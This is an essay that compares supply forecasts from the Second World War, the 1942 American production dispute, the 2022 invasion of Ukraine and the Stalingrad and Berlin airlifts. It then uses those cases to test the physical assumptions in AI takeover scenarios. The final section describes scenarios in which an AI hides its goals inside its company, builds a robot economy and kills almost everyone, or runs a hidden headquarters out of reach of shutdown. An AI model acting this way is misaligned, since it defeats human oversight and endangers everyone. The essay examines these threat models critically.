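Eisenhower had good reasons to try the operation. The airborne divisions were fresh and idle in England, and he knew that they would put little extra strain on the supply lines across France. The Allied advance was losing momentum, and he wanted a bridgehead over the Rhine before it stopped. Even a partial success would give the British more room for the later fight to open the port of Antwerp. MacDonald suggests that the decision has drawn less criticism than others of the period because the operation failed narrowly and commanders who are winning have more licence to take risks.

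### Full depots in Normandy

The wider supply crisis was a shortage of transport. The depots in Normandy held ample stocks, but by mid-September American supply lines were 450 miles long and still began at Cherbourg and the invasion beaches. Allied bombing and German demolition had crippled the railways between there and the front. Lack of petrol stopped the US Third Army for five days at the Meuse and a corps of the First Army for four days at the Belgian frontier.

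The Americans' best-known remedy was the Red Ball Express, a system of roads reserved for supply trucks. In September it moved about 6,900 tons a day past its control point at Saint-Lô, but the average trip took 71 hours. By the end of the month 5,750 vehicles needed major repairs.

Moving trucks to the long hauls left too few on the coast, where the number of truck companies clearing the ports fell to sixteen or fewer. Cargo piled up on the beaches, and more than a hundred Liberty ships, the standard American freighters, waited to unload. The Americans were landing less than 35,000 tons a day, several thousand tons below their needs, and could not move even that amount inland.

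Air supply also fell whenever the airborne army prepared an operation. Early in September SHAEF took transport aircraft off supply flights for a drop at Tournai in Belgium, then cancelled the drop because ground troops got there first. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American 12th Army Group, estimated that the six-day interruption had deprived his armies of 823 tons a day, roughly what one and a quarter divisions needed. Market Garden then interrupted the flights again. Bradley resented these losses, but MacDonald doubts that the missing cargo explains why the American armies halted in mid-September. The troops were tired, their equipment was worn out, and they had reached rugged country and the West Wall.

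Antwerp could have eased the supply shortage, since it was much closer to the front than Cherbourg and the British captured it almost undamaged on 4 September. But the port lies about 60 miles from the sea, and the Germans still held both banks of the Schelde estuary. Market Garden occupied Second Army, which left only the First Canadian Army, already busy with other ports, to clear the banks. Eisenhower accepted the delay, though he wrote to Montgomery during the battle, "Of course, we need Antwerp."

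Roberson (2018), in *The Quandary of Allied Logistics from D-Day to the Rhine*, argues that the war might have ended sooner if the Allies had put Antwerp first. Montgomery gave the estuary full priority on 16 October, and the first Liberty ship entered the port on 28 November, about six weeks later. At that pace, an effort begun on 10 September might have opened Antwerp in late October. It could have gone faster, because the Germans would have had less time to prepare, or slower, because many of the troops who had escaped from the Channel coast were still crossing the estuary. Either way, the Allies would have gained about a month of much better supply, too late to continue the September pursuit but perhaps in time for a stronger attack in November.

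MacDonald defends Eisenhower's choice as reasonable at the time. Until early September the Allies hoped to use the ports of Brittany and expected most of the Channel ports to open soon. Some officers thought Germany was about to collapse, as it had in 1918, in which case Antwerp would have mattered only for supplying the occupation.

### Frankfurt, Berlin or the Ruhr

Montgomery wanted the Allies to halt their other armies and put everything into one thrust in the north. Some American officers wanted the same for the Third Army further south. Eisenhower preferred to bring all his armies up to the Rhine before the final invasion, a policy that became known as the broad front.

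Roland Ruppenthal, the US Army's official historian of supply in Europe, complains in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* that supporters of a single thrust neglect supply. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, a chapter of the official history, reports what the wartime staffs found when they tested both proposals.

The Allies could probably have supplied a southern thrust by ten or twelve divisions of the Third Army across the Rhine as far as Frankfurt, provided that the other American armies stood still, the British stopped near the Seine and bombers helped to carry supplies. Eisenhower had other reasons for rejecting it. The advance would have had a northern flank 300 miles long and would have delayed the opening of Antwerp's port indefinitely. It would not have taken Germany's political or industrial centre, so it could have ended the war only if the shock made the Germans surrender. In the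 terms of American planning doctrine, the thrust was feasible but probably not adequate.

The staff compared how many truck companies it could find with how many three British and two American corps would need for a northern thrust to Berlin.

| | Truck companies |
|---|---|
| Needed | 489 |
| Already available | 347 |
| Taken from immobilised divisions | 181 |
| Equivalent of 2,000 tons a day by air | 60 |
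| Total available | 588 |

On paper this left almost a hundred companies to spare. But 22 American divisions would have had to stop where they were, ten of them without their transport. Only three of the five corps would have gone to Berlin, and the one American corps among them, with three divisions, would have had reduced supplies. The staff also assumed that by 15 September both army groups would be on the Rhine and Antwerp would be handling 1,500 tons a day. Neither happened, and the official history therefore calls the plan "quite infeasible". The airlift was doubtful too, because the staff was counting on transport aircraft that Market Garden needed at the same time.

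The Ruhr, just across the Rhine, was a much nearer goal. In *Supplying War*, van Creveld calculated that the Allies could have supplied an advance as far as Dortmund, at the eastern end of the district. He was less sure that their supply organisation was flexible enough to redirect its effort in time.

The official American figures allow a similar rough count. It assumes that the Third Army stops completely and the First Army receives all its supplies, that each division needs 650 tons a day, and that Dortmund lies 90 miles beyond the existing 450-mile supply line. It also assumes that the aircraft return to supply flights and deliver the 823 tons a day that Bradley had lost.

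| | Tons per day | Divisions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to First and Third Armies in mid-September | 5,800 | 8.9 |
| The same transport working as far as Dortmund | about 4,800 | 7.4 |
| With air supply added | about 5,650 | 8.7 |

The First Army had nine divisions, so it could almost have reached Dortmund on full supplies. Miles Graham, Montgomery's chief supply officer, was confident that he could support the British and Canadians through the Channel ports without Antwerp. Three British corps might have added about eight divisions, for a total of sixteen or seventeen. That total is close to an upper limit, because the Third Army would have needed some supplies even on the defensive, and every 650 tons a day that it received would have left the thrust with supplies for one fewer division.

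Van Creveld and the official historians therefore disagree less about the Ruhr than one might expect. SHAEF believed it could support the armies as far as the Ruhr, but no farther for the time being. Its planners thought Bradley could keep 20 of his 29 divisions fighting on the Rhine at the beginning of October. They set strict conditions for an advance later that month, including slight opposition, 2,000 tons of supplies a day by air, and success within about two weeks.

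It is less clear whether sixteen divisions would have been enough. SHAEF estimated that the Germans had fifteen full-strength divisions to defend the West Wall and that up to a dozen more might arrive during September. Eisenhower also told Montgomery that a long thrust would have to leave one division after another behind to guard its flanks. After the war, several German generals, including Günther Blumentritt, said that a concentrated northern attack would have broken their front. They knew how weak that front had been, but they did not know what supplying such an attack would have required of the Allies.

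The Allies lacked the supplies to attack everywhere at once on a broad front, so Eisenhower ordered the armies to take turns, with Montgomery first and the Third Army last. He also had political reasons to avoid a single thrust. The historian Stephen Ambrose argued that Eisenhower would never have given all the glory to either the British or the Americans, however good the plan.

### The forecasts that the armies overran

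The supply officers' earlier forecasts affect how far their verdicts about Berlin can be trusted. Before the invasion, they had worked out where the armies would be at each stage and how many divisions they could supply there.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Armies reach the Seine | 4 September | 24 August |
| American divisions supplied on 4 September | 12, at the Seine | 16, about 150 miles beyond it |
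| Americans reach the German border near Aachen | May 1945 | mid-September 1944 |

Ruppenthal calculates that between 25 August and 12 September the armies covered ground that the planners had expected to take 260 days. The planners had expected a pause of at least a month at the Seine, and had not thought they could support even a minor advance from the Aisne until early November.

The dates are weaker evidence against the supply officers than they seem. The planners had assumed the Germans would defend each large river in turn, so their timetable was mainly a forecast of enemy resistance. But their estimate of how many divisions they could support at a given distance was a judgement about supply, and in September they supported more divisions than estimated, much further forward.

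They did so while short of supplies. According to Ruppenthal, the First Army received 3,300 tons a day and the Third Army 2,500, only about half of what they required. Even so, the transport system did more work than the planners had expected. Supplying twelve divisions at the Seine, about 230 miles from Cherbourg, would have taken roughly 1.8 million ton-miles a day. Carrying the two armies' 5,800 tons over 450 miles took about 2.6 million, roughly 45% more.

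According to *The Tyranny of Logistics*, the Americans found the extra capacity by stripping new divisions of their trucks, taking vehicles away from the ports, using the armies' own transport for long hauls and largely halting the replacement of worn-out equipment. Some units hijacked supplies or diverted whole truck companies. The official history concludes that the original estimates were sound and that the armies had kept going by using up capacity they would need later.

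Van Creveld is more critical of the planners. He thinks they overestimated the supplies needed for Normandy, and he values improvisation more than they did. He opens *War of the accountants*, his chapter on 1944, by arguing that past campaigns show no clear link between preparation and success. Napoleon won in 1805 and 1809 with very little preparation, but failed in Russia in 1812 after unprecedentedly thorough preparation.

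Both views fit part of the evidence. The planners badly underestimated what an army could do for a few weeks against a fleeing enemy, when it fired few shells and its vehicles were still fairly new. If the 5,800 tons went to sixteen divisions, each received about 360 tons a day instead of the planned 650, yet the advance continued. A SHAEF officer who used 650 tons per division to test a short dash for the Ruhr would have set the limit too low.

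The planners were much more accurate about a long campaign. In late September Bradley's headquarters asked for 19,000 tons a day for the first half of October, plus 100,000 tons to replace lost equipment and build up small reserves. Deliveries to the forward areas in September had averaged 8,000 to 10,000 tons a day. The supply organisation replied that it could not meet even daily needs in October and did not expect to build up reserves in all the army areas until mid-November.

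## Were supply failures foreseen, and have such warnings been wrong?

In September 1944 the American supply officers put figures and dates on their warning before anyone knew how the autumn would turn out. Most verdicts on failed campaigns are reached after the outcome is known. A historian who knows where an army stopped can usually find a shortage of trucks there, because armies are short of something almost everywhere. Forecasts are a better test of the method, as long as they are specific enough to be proved wrong.

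### The German estimate of 1940–41

Historians generally report that in November 1940 Eduard Wagner, the German army's chief supply officer, estimated that he could supply an invasion of the Soviet Union with enough fuel to advance 700 to 800 kilometres and enough food and ammunition for about twenty days. The army would then have to halt while the railways caught up. Megargee notes in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that the objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the start lines.

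According to H. G. W. Davie's *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017), the German army enlarged its reserve of heavy trucks from 19,000 to 60,000 tonnes of capacity, enough for about 9 million tonne-kilometres of work a day. The 135 invading divisions needed 32,000 tonnes a day, which the trucks could deliver up to about 280 kilometres away. But the plan was to build up depots at Minsk and supply a second great battle around Smolensk from there, at distances of up to 400 kilometres. At 400 kilometres, the trucks could deliver about 22,500 tonnes a day, or 70% of the requirement.

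The generals mostly dealt with these limits by assuming the enemy would lose before the army reached them. They expected to destroy the Red Army west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers and to finish the campaign in 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week halt for resupply. Harvard Law School's *War Diary; Armed Forces Operations Staff*, a German record, describes how Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, presented the plan to Hitler on 5 December 1940. Hitler agreed, and added that the most important goal was to stop the Russians withdrawing with their front unbroken. Otherwise, the Germans would have to fight them again beyond the reach of the supply trucks.

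The invasion began on 22 June 1941, and within a month 25% to 30% of the army's transport vehicles were out of action. Losing a quarter of the heavy trucks would have cut the trucks' reach to about 210 kilometres. The railways also fell short of the plan, which called for 72 supply trains a day, 24 for each of the three army groups. Halder's diary, a source for CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*, records only 30 or 40 a day in late July and an average of 59 by 11 September.

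German engineers had converted more than 16,000 kilometres of track from the Russian gauge by 8 August, so a shortage of track was not what limited supply. But to keep up with the armies, they had put off repairing signals, telephones and engine depots. Davie adds that the transport officer of the central army group did not realise until August that 24 trains a day could run only if someone unloaded them on arrival. After the battle of Smolensk, the army group paused for more than a month and still lacked the supplies to go on to Moscow.

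The German army did go on in October and came close to Moscow, which is 1,070 kilometres from the Polish border. Wagner's estimate was therefore too low as an absolute limit, but about right for how far the army could advance before stopping to resupply. By November the average German infantry division was at 65% of its strength and the average armoured division at 35%.

Supply was only part of the problem. Halder had expected about 200 Soviet divisions but had counted 360 by 11 August. The historian Russell Stolfi, quoted in the forum thread *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, argues that the railway to Smolensk could have supported an offensive against Moscow before the middle of August. The train counts make this doubtful, and German-gauge trains did not start unloading at Smolensk until late August.

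Wagner's letters show how quickly people revise their accounts of what they foresaw. On 5 October 1941 he wrote that "the last great collapse stands immediately before us". On 24 October, with the army stuck in mud, he wrote that a long, hard war had been clear since the end of the previous year, a claim that would give him too much credit for foresight if read alone.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

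In the United States the question was whether the economy could make what the armed forces had ordered. The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of industrial mobilisation, had a small Planning Committee. Its minutes, published by the War Production Board, name Robert Nathan as chairman and Simon Kuznets as head of the section for programme analysis and research. Kuznets had helped to create national income statistics in the 1930s. These gave him an estimate of everything the economy could produce, from which he could subtract what civilians had to have. He also checked the military programme against supplies of labour, raw materials and factory space. (Input-output tables, which trace what each industry buys from the others, would later allow finer versions of this count.)

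The armed forces' objectives for 1943 came to about $93 billion, but Kuznets and Nathan thought that industry could deliver only about $75 billion. They argued that excessive goals would do harm because factories would compete for the same metals and turn out weapons that lacked essential parts. HistoryNet cites aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. Building new factories would make matters worse in the short run, since construction used steel immediately but the factories would take a long time to start producing.

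Nathan sent the findings to the army in September 1942. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, replied that they should "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". After about two weeks of quarrelling, the military accepted that its objectives should not far exceed estimated maximum production. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, in turn agreed to a Controlled Materials Plan, run jointly by civilians and soldiers. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion.

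Production in 1942 bore out the general warning. Time reported Nelson's figure of $59 billion for the year's war production, which was $9 billion, or 13%, below the original goal. The forecast for 1943 cannot be checked, because the chiefs cut the goals and industry never attempted the larger programme.

The ceiling also depended on how well the government organised production, and Kuznets was estimating what the economy could produce with the organisation it had. *Industrial Mobilization* calls the American effort inefficient because it took from August 1939 to May 1943 to settle on a final structure, and argues that output could have been higher still.

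### Vershinin's ninety miles

Three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, War on the Rocks published *Feeding the Bear* (2021), a forecast by Alex Vershinin, a US Army officer who had run supply experiments. His calculation, which he called "simple beer math", assumed that a truck drives at 45 miles an hour, takes an hour to load and another to unload, and works twelve hours a day. It can make three trips a day to a point 45 miles away, two to 90 miles and one to 180. Vershinin concluded that the Russian army did not have enough trucks to meet its needs more than 90 miles beyond its supply dumps. To reach 180 miles, it would have to double the trucks in each supply brigade, to about 400.

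Vershinin's main subject was an attack on the Baltic states or Poland. He gave Ukraine only a paragraph, in which he advised readers to judge Russian intentions by the supply dumps near the border instead of counting battalions. He concluded that the Russian army could advance no more than 90 miles beyond the former Soviet Union, where the Russian railway gauge ends. Ukraine has the Russian gauge, so an army that captured its railways could go further. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Gap Week* (2021), thought Vershinin had "a clearly valid point" but was not sure he would "bet the Baltic entirely" on the analysis.

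Russia attacked on 24 February 2022 along half a dozen or more routes. *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023) puts the advance to Kyiv at roughly 90 miles and the one to Kherson, in the south, at roughly 120. Problems showed within days. A column up to 40 miles long stood almost motionless outside Kyiv, and two tank regiments abandoned more than 40 tanks for lack of fuel. In mid-March, the analyst Phillips O'Brien noted that only one Russian thrust, from Sumy towards Kyiv, had gone well beyond 140 kilometres (about 87 miles), according to The Bulwark's *Russia's Logistical Nightmare Will Keep Getting Worse*. Russian troops left the Kyiv region by 2 April.

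The forecast held up well, but Kyiv is a weak test of it. The city is about 90 miles along the Russian route of advance, so the army would have halted in much the same place whether Ukrainian defenders stopped it or it ran out of trucks. The Russians advanced further in the south because they captured railway lines there, whereas in the north and north-east they bypassed cities that the railways ran through.

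Vershinin's next forecast was less accurate. In *Russia's Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia's Advance*, published by the Modern War Institute on 10 March 2022, he wrote that the supply difficulties were unlikely to be fatal. He expected the Russians to resume their offensive in bounds of 90 to 120 miles once they had opened new railheads, with Kyiv taking longer than the south. They gave up on Kyiv about three weeks later. He had recognized that armies can repair their supply lines, but Ukrainian resistance did not give the Russians time to do so around Kyiv.

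*Russian Logistics and Sustainment Failures in the Ukraine Conflict* (Martin, Barnett and McCarthy, 2023) later made a more detailed calculation for Russia's 20th Guards Army, which had about 20,500 men. The army needed 4,350 tons of supplies a day, based on 200 kilograms per soldier plus shells for heavy fighting. Its supply brigade could carry 1,870 tons per trip, so it could deliver 5,610 tons a day at 45 miles (three trips), 3,740 at 90 (two) and 1,870 at 180 (one). The study put the army's reach at 60 to 70 miles and called the invasion "barely executable in the best of conditions".

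They borrowed Vershinin's truck speed, loading times and working day, so this is not independent confirmation. The result is also very sensitive to those inputs. The table applies the delivery formula to the same army, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reach from the depot |
|---|---|
| Figures as given | about 70 miles |
| Convoys average 30 miles an hour instead of 45 | about 47 miles |
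| Trucks work 18 hours a day instead of 12 | about 130 miles |
| The army needs half as much | about 187 miles |

All these changes are plausible for at least a few days. Martin and colleagues themselves think trucks might have worked 50% longer at the start of an invasion. So 90 miles is a reasonable central figure, but the true limit for a short advance could have been well above or below it.

Some researchers think the supply failure followed the military one. Skoglund, Listou and Ekström (2022), in *Russian Logistics in the Ukrainian War*, judge that the original plan to seize Kyiv probably had adequate supplies. It failed for other reasons, and the Russians then switched to a kind of operation they had not prepared to supply. Martin and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute the shortages largely to Russian planners underestimating the resistance. Quickly seizing an undefended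 capital takes little ammunition, so the planners, like those in 1941, considered their supplies sufficient because they assumed the enemy would collapse.

### Stalingrad and Berlin

Airlifts allow a cleaner comparison because all the supplies arrive by one route and are weighed. In late November 1942, Soviet armies surrounded the German Sixth Army, more than 250,000 men, at Stalingrad. Its commander, Friedrich Paulus, asked for 700 tons a day by air and said he would need 1,500 once his stores ran out. Hermann Göring, head of the Luftwaffe, promised 500.

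Martin Fiebig, the local air corps commander whose men would have to fly the airlift, and his superior, Wolfram von Richthofen, warned in advance that it was impossible. Halder's successor, Kurt Zeitzler, told Hitler the same, but Hitler accepted Göring's assurance that it could be done. Hitler also had a precedent. Earlier that year the Luftwaffe had supplied about 100,000 surrounded men at Demyansk, south of Leningrad, for three months. It delivered about 270 tons a day and lost some 265 aircraft.

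Simple arithmetic was enough to support the warning. The standard transport, the Junkers 52, carried about two tons, so delivering 500 tons a day required 250 landings. The Luftwaffe began with about 300 transports. If a third of them were fit to fly in the Russian winter and each made one trip a day, they would deliver 200 tons. Delivering 500 tons at that rate would have taken 750 aircraft, and the Luftwaffe was also flying men and fuel to Tunisia.

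In June 1948 the Soviet authorities closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Lucius Clay, the American military governor, at first thought he could fly in 600 or 700 tons a day. The city needed about 4,500, mostly coal. The C-47s then on hand carried about three tons each, so delivering that much would have taken 1,500 landings a day. Based on these figures, a staff officer could reasonably have said that week that supplying the city by air was infeasible.

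| | Stalingrad | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Required per day | 700 tons, later 1,500 | 4,500 tons, raised to 5,620 in October 1948 |
| Promised or first expected | 500 tons | 600–700 tons |
| Delivered per day, on average | about 117 tons | about 5,000 tons |
| Best day | 289 tons | 12,941 tons |
| Main aircraft and load | Junkers 52, 2 tons | C-54, about 10 tons |
| Duration | 10 weeks | 15 months |
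| Aircraft lost | about 490 | about 25 |

The larger aircraft made the most obvious difference. Delivering 4,500 tons a day required about 450 landings with C-54s instead of 1,500. The Americans eventually assembled about 225 C-54s. If 60% were flying and each made three trips a day, they would bring in about 4,000 tons. The British carried nearly a quarter of the total.

Berlin also had better airfields. It started with two large ones, Tempelhof and Gatow, and labourers built a third at Tegel in a few months. Radar controllers talked pilots down through low cloud, and ground crews cut the time an aircraft spent in Berlin to about half an hour. At Stalingrad most of the traffic went through one field, Pitomnik, where men cleared snow and unloaded by hand, often under fire. Soviet tanks overran the main supply airfield at Tatsinskaya on 24 December, which lengthened the flight from roughly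 250 kilometres to about 400, and Pitomnik fell on 16 January.

Bad weather hurt both operations. In November 1948 fog held the Berlin airlift to about 3,800 tons a day, two-thirds of its target. But the Soviets did not shoot at the aircraft, and the city could make up for bad days later.

Having time to expand the airlift may have mattered as much as any other factor. Up to the end of August, the Berlin airlift averaged about 2,800 tons a day, or 63% of the original requirement. Over a similar period at Stalingrad, the Luftwaffe delivered 23% of what Göring had promised. Berlin started with about five weeks of food and six of coal, and its heating needs did not peak until winter. By April 1949, deliveries had reached nearly 8,000 tons a day, more than ten times Clay's first estimate. The Sixth Army had small stocks and needed supplies immediately, so doubling the Luftwaffe's fleet by spring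 would have been too late.

### How reliable are such warnings?

These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people chose to study most of them after something went wrong, and campaigns that succeed on thin supplies attract less attention. In the first days of the war in Ukraine, Good Authority's *The Russian invasion has some logistical problems. That doesn't mean it's doomed* pointed out that supply problems are common in successful operations too, and shortages become decisive only as they accumulate. The American army that invaded Iraq in 2003 had to pause for lack of trucks and supplies, as Vershinin noted, but it still took Baghdad. If it had lost, historians would probably have emphasized that pause.

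Warnings that people heed also go untested. If a commander cancels an attack because his staff says he cannot supply it, nobody learns whether the staff was right. Judging how reliable such warnings are would require a list of every plan that supply officers called infeasible, including those that went ahead and succeeded and those that never started. Historians do not seem to have compiled one.

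The figures can be badly wrong even when the conclusion is right. In March 1942 American intelligence analysts, working partly from the *New York Times*, estimated what the German army in Russia had needed and what its railways could carry. The CIA later checked their report against Halder's diary.

| | American estimate | Halder's diary |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition used per day, early August 1941 | 66,082 tons | 8,220 tons |
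| Supply trains per day | 275 | 59 in September |

The analysts had assumed, among other things, that the Germans replaced nearly all their losses. Their estimate of total German supply needs was four to five times too high, but so was their estimate of the railways' capacity, and the two errors largely cancelled out. They concluded that the Germans had suffered temporary and local shortages but no general one, which was roughly right. A feasibility verdict depends on the ratio of need to capacity, so it can still be right when a large error affects both, but not when it affects only the need.

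Errors of that second kind are common, because supply officers have good reason to pad their requests. A surplus does them little harm, while a shortage may lose them a battle and damage their reputation. An army can also get by on less than the standard allowance for a while, which is one reason the Allied forecasts of 1944 proved too cautious. Paulus's figures had less padding than most. His 700 tons for the equivalent of ten divisions was about half what the American analysts had allowed for a single infantry division in heavy fighting.

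Clay went wrong by treating his existing fleet as fixed, not because of padding. Forecasts that cover a few weeks, like Vershinin's first, are less prone to this error because new trucks, aircraft and railway lines take time to add. Vershinin had also said that Russia could call up civilian trucks and reservists, though with serious political consequences. By April 2022 Russian units were using commandeered civilian trucks, and that autumn the government called up nearly 300,000 men.

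The stalled column outside Kyiv was, alone, a poor guide to Russian supply the following summer. The Russians concentrated on the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, close to their own railways. In the first 19 days of April they moved more than 13,600 tonnes of fuel to a single station there. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate that Russian guns in the Donbas fired about 20,000 shells a day, which is 250 truckloads at Vershinin's rate of 50 truckloads for 4,000 shells. The Russians sustained this until Ukraine received long-range American rockets and began to destroy the depots near the front.

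## What do AI takeover and rapid build-up scenarios assume about the physical world?

Vershinin could count existing Russian trucks, but people who describe how AI systems might take control of the world have to forecast machines that mostly do not exist yet. A supply officer would still ask how much compute the AI has (the chips and running time available to train and operate AI systems), where its energy comes from, who makes its machines, how it gets access to land, factories and workers, and who maintains everything.

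*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of these scenarios, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the team wrote first and based on what seemed most plausible to them, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the AI ends up in control.

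### Superintelligence first, factories afterwards

OpenBrain's AI systems take over more and more of the company's research. In December 2027 they reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Little has changed outside the data centres by then. Alexander explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Sceptics expect that a shortage of compute will slow AI research and that the time needed to build factories will delay automation. If both happen, each generation of AI has to wait for the factories that make the next generation's chips, and the change takes decades. The scenario assumes that better researchers get more out of the same chips, so the shortage of compute holds research back less. AI can then reach superintelligence first and solve the problem of building factories afterwards.

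The story's best arithmetic covers computing power and electricity. In late 2025 OpenBrain has computing power equal to 2.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024, and draws 2 gigawatts. In 2026 it needs 6 gigawatts, and AI worldwide needs 38. The American share is 33 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. By June 2027 the company uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model and another 25% for experiments. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team did much of its compute forecast early and used the results in the story. Anyone can check such figures against real chips and power stations, so they are useful even if they prove wrong.

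The AI also stays inside the company that built it, whereas in many older stories a rogue AI escapes at the first opportunity. Lifland argued that an escaped AI would find few chips it could use unnoticed, because the leading companies control most chips. An AI that stays keeps its access to the company's computers and gradually gains influence over the company and the government. This is a sensible way to secure computing power, but it depends on nobody discovering what the AI wants.

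### A million robots a month

The physical build-up takes up most of the remaining two and a half years.

| Date | What happens in the story | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | A forecasting model with wide uncertainty |
| Mid-2028 | The United States and China open special economic zones for new factories | An argument about their arms race |
| End of 2028 | The zones make "a million new robots per month" | A comparison with the Second World War |
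| Late 2029 | The zones are full, and more open around the world | None |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled the new zones and "large parts of the ocean" | None |
| Mid-2030 | The AI, no longer dependent on human labour, kills almost everyone | An argument about the order of events |

In the zones, the AI plans production and the governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay. These workers build the first factories, with the AI directing them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. The scenario describes the start of an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour.

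The figure of a million robots a month is based on how fast countries converted their factories to war production in the 1940s. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times faster, and call this "a reasonable guess". Alexander puts the wartime conversion, including Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, at about three years. A fifth of that is roughly seven months, which fits the scenario's dates in the second half of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not show, however, why the factor should be five and not two or ten. Alexander refers readers to an essay by the writer Benjamin Todd for the robot numbers.

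Alexander takes the scenario to mean that a superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three, and writes, "I have to admit I'm skeptical". He adds that his co-authors have done the research and that he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

Alexander is more confident that the AI would get the money, government support and factories it asked for. Investors would want a share, and neither government could risk letting the other get ahead. OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the American car makers except Tesla combined, so it could have bought Ford. Ford's plants, trained staff and suppliers would be a real head start, but new machine tools would not arrive any sooner if their makers already had full order books. He also suggests that the zones could be in "a random desert", since AIs would not mind. But the factories would still need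 water, roads and power lines, just as the British needed docks at Basra.

### How fast the robot economy grows

Doubling time is how long a growing stock or rate of output takes to double. In *AI 2027*, the zones would double in about a year without outside trade, but they double faster because they can trade with everyone else.

The paper supports this with a calculation about a car factory. Tesla's plant in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tons. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet and weighs 365,000 tons. If the plant weighed as much per square foot, it would weigh about 590,000 tons and would make its own weight in cars in less than five months. The plant is probably lighter than that, according to the paper, so the time would be even shorter.

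The sum is correct, but it covers only the last stage of the supply chain. A car plant assembles parts that other companies have made, using steel from other companies' mills and machines that it cannot build itself. A fair test would add the weight of the mines, steelworks, power stations and chip plants that the cars depend on, and would measure how long the whole system takes to produce another system like it.

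The authors' other comparisons range from China's economy, which has doubled in less than a decade, to some plants and insects, which double in weeks. They say all of this is hard to predict, and they basically agree with the account of an industrial explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

According to a note to the scenario, trade helps the robot economy most while it is young, because it depends on shipments from humans and there is plenty of existing equipment to "cannibalize". Later it needs more than humans can supply. The German army had a similar problem in 1914, when its horses needed more fodder than the countryside could supply and nobody had arranged to feed them. The AI plans ahead, and its factories have built mining robots and solar panels by the time it needs them. The scenario says of the economy's raw materials, "We don't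 think it would run out", because superintelligences would find new mines and better ways to process ore. It doesn't give tonnages or say how long it takes to open a mine.

The story's growth rate also fits poorly with the size of the robot economy at the end. Starting from a million robots a month and doubling output every year, the zones would make about 21 million more robots in the 14 months to early 2030. The authors say elsewhere that economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times. That would cut today's doubling time of 20 years to seven or eight months and raise the total to about 28 million. Either total is roughly one robot for every 200 people of working age, which seems far too few to fill the zones and large parts of the ocean with industry. Perhaps most of the robot economy consists of other machines, or perhaps its doubling time falls to weeks,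 which the authors consider possible, but it is unclear from the story which.

### Why the AI waits until 2030

In the scenario, the AI waits more than two years after humans have lost any real chance of stopping it. Lifland explained that it wants to be sure of a base that could survive alone. That would make it a self-sufficient AI, one that could maintain and enlarge its physical base without human work. The scenario is right to include this delay, because an AI that got rid of its workers too early would soon lose its electricity.

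They did not work out how long such a base would take to build. Asked why the takeover comes so late, Lifland replied, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." A proper estimate would have to include chip production. In the scenario, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027. The narrative for 2028 to 2030 covers factories, laboratories, robots and solar panels, but not how chip production moves into the robot economy. Lifland said in the interview that the robots would probably build chip plants too.

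### Karnofsky's hidden headquarters

Shorter arguments for AI takeover leave out more of these steps. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs no cleverer than humans could still win by outnumbering them. He takes his estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra.

Karnofsky's calculation assumes that someone builds human-level AI around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky states his assumptions and shows his working in the footnotes.

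He does not convert the result into electricity, but *AI 2027* allows a rough conversion because its 2-gigawatt network could perform 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. At that efficiency, 300 million copies would need about 80 gigawatts, twice the scenario's figure for all the world's AI in 2026. Chips made in 2036 would presumably need much less power.

Karnofsky's AIs need at least one "AI headquarters", where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down, and its electricity use could reveal it. They might recruit people to rent the property, or secretly use a company's own data centre. He suggests that a huge population of AIs could live in a small space, "potentially underground". Even if chips became ten times more efficient, 300 million copies would draw 8 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce, and someone would notice. With the same chips, 300,000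 copies would need only about 8 megawatts and be far easier to hide, but the AIs would lose their advantage in numbers. Karnofsky could answer that the copies need not be in one place, since he also describes AIs scattered across other people's hardware. He calls this part of the essay "necessarily speculative" and offers it as a set of examples.

### Yudkowsky's route through nanotechnology

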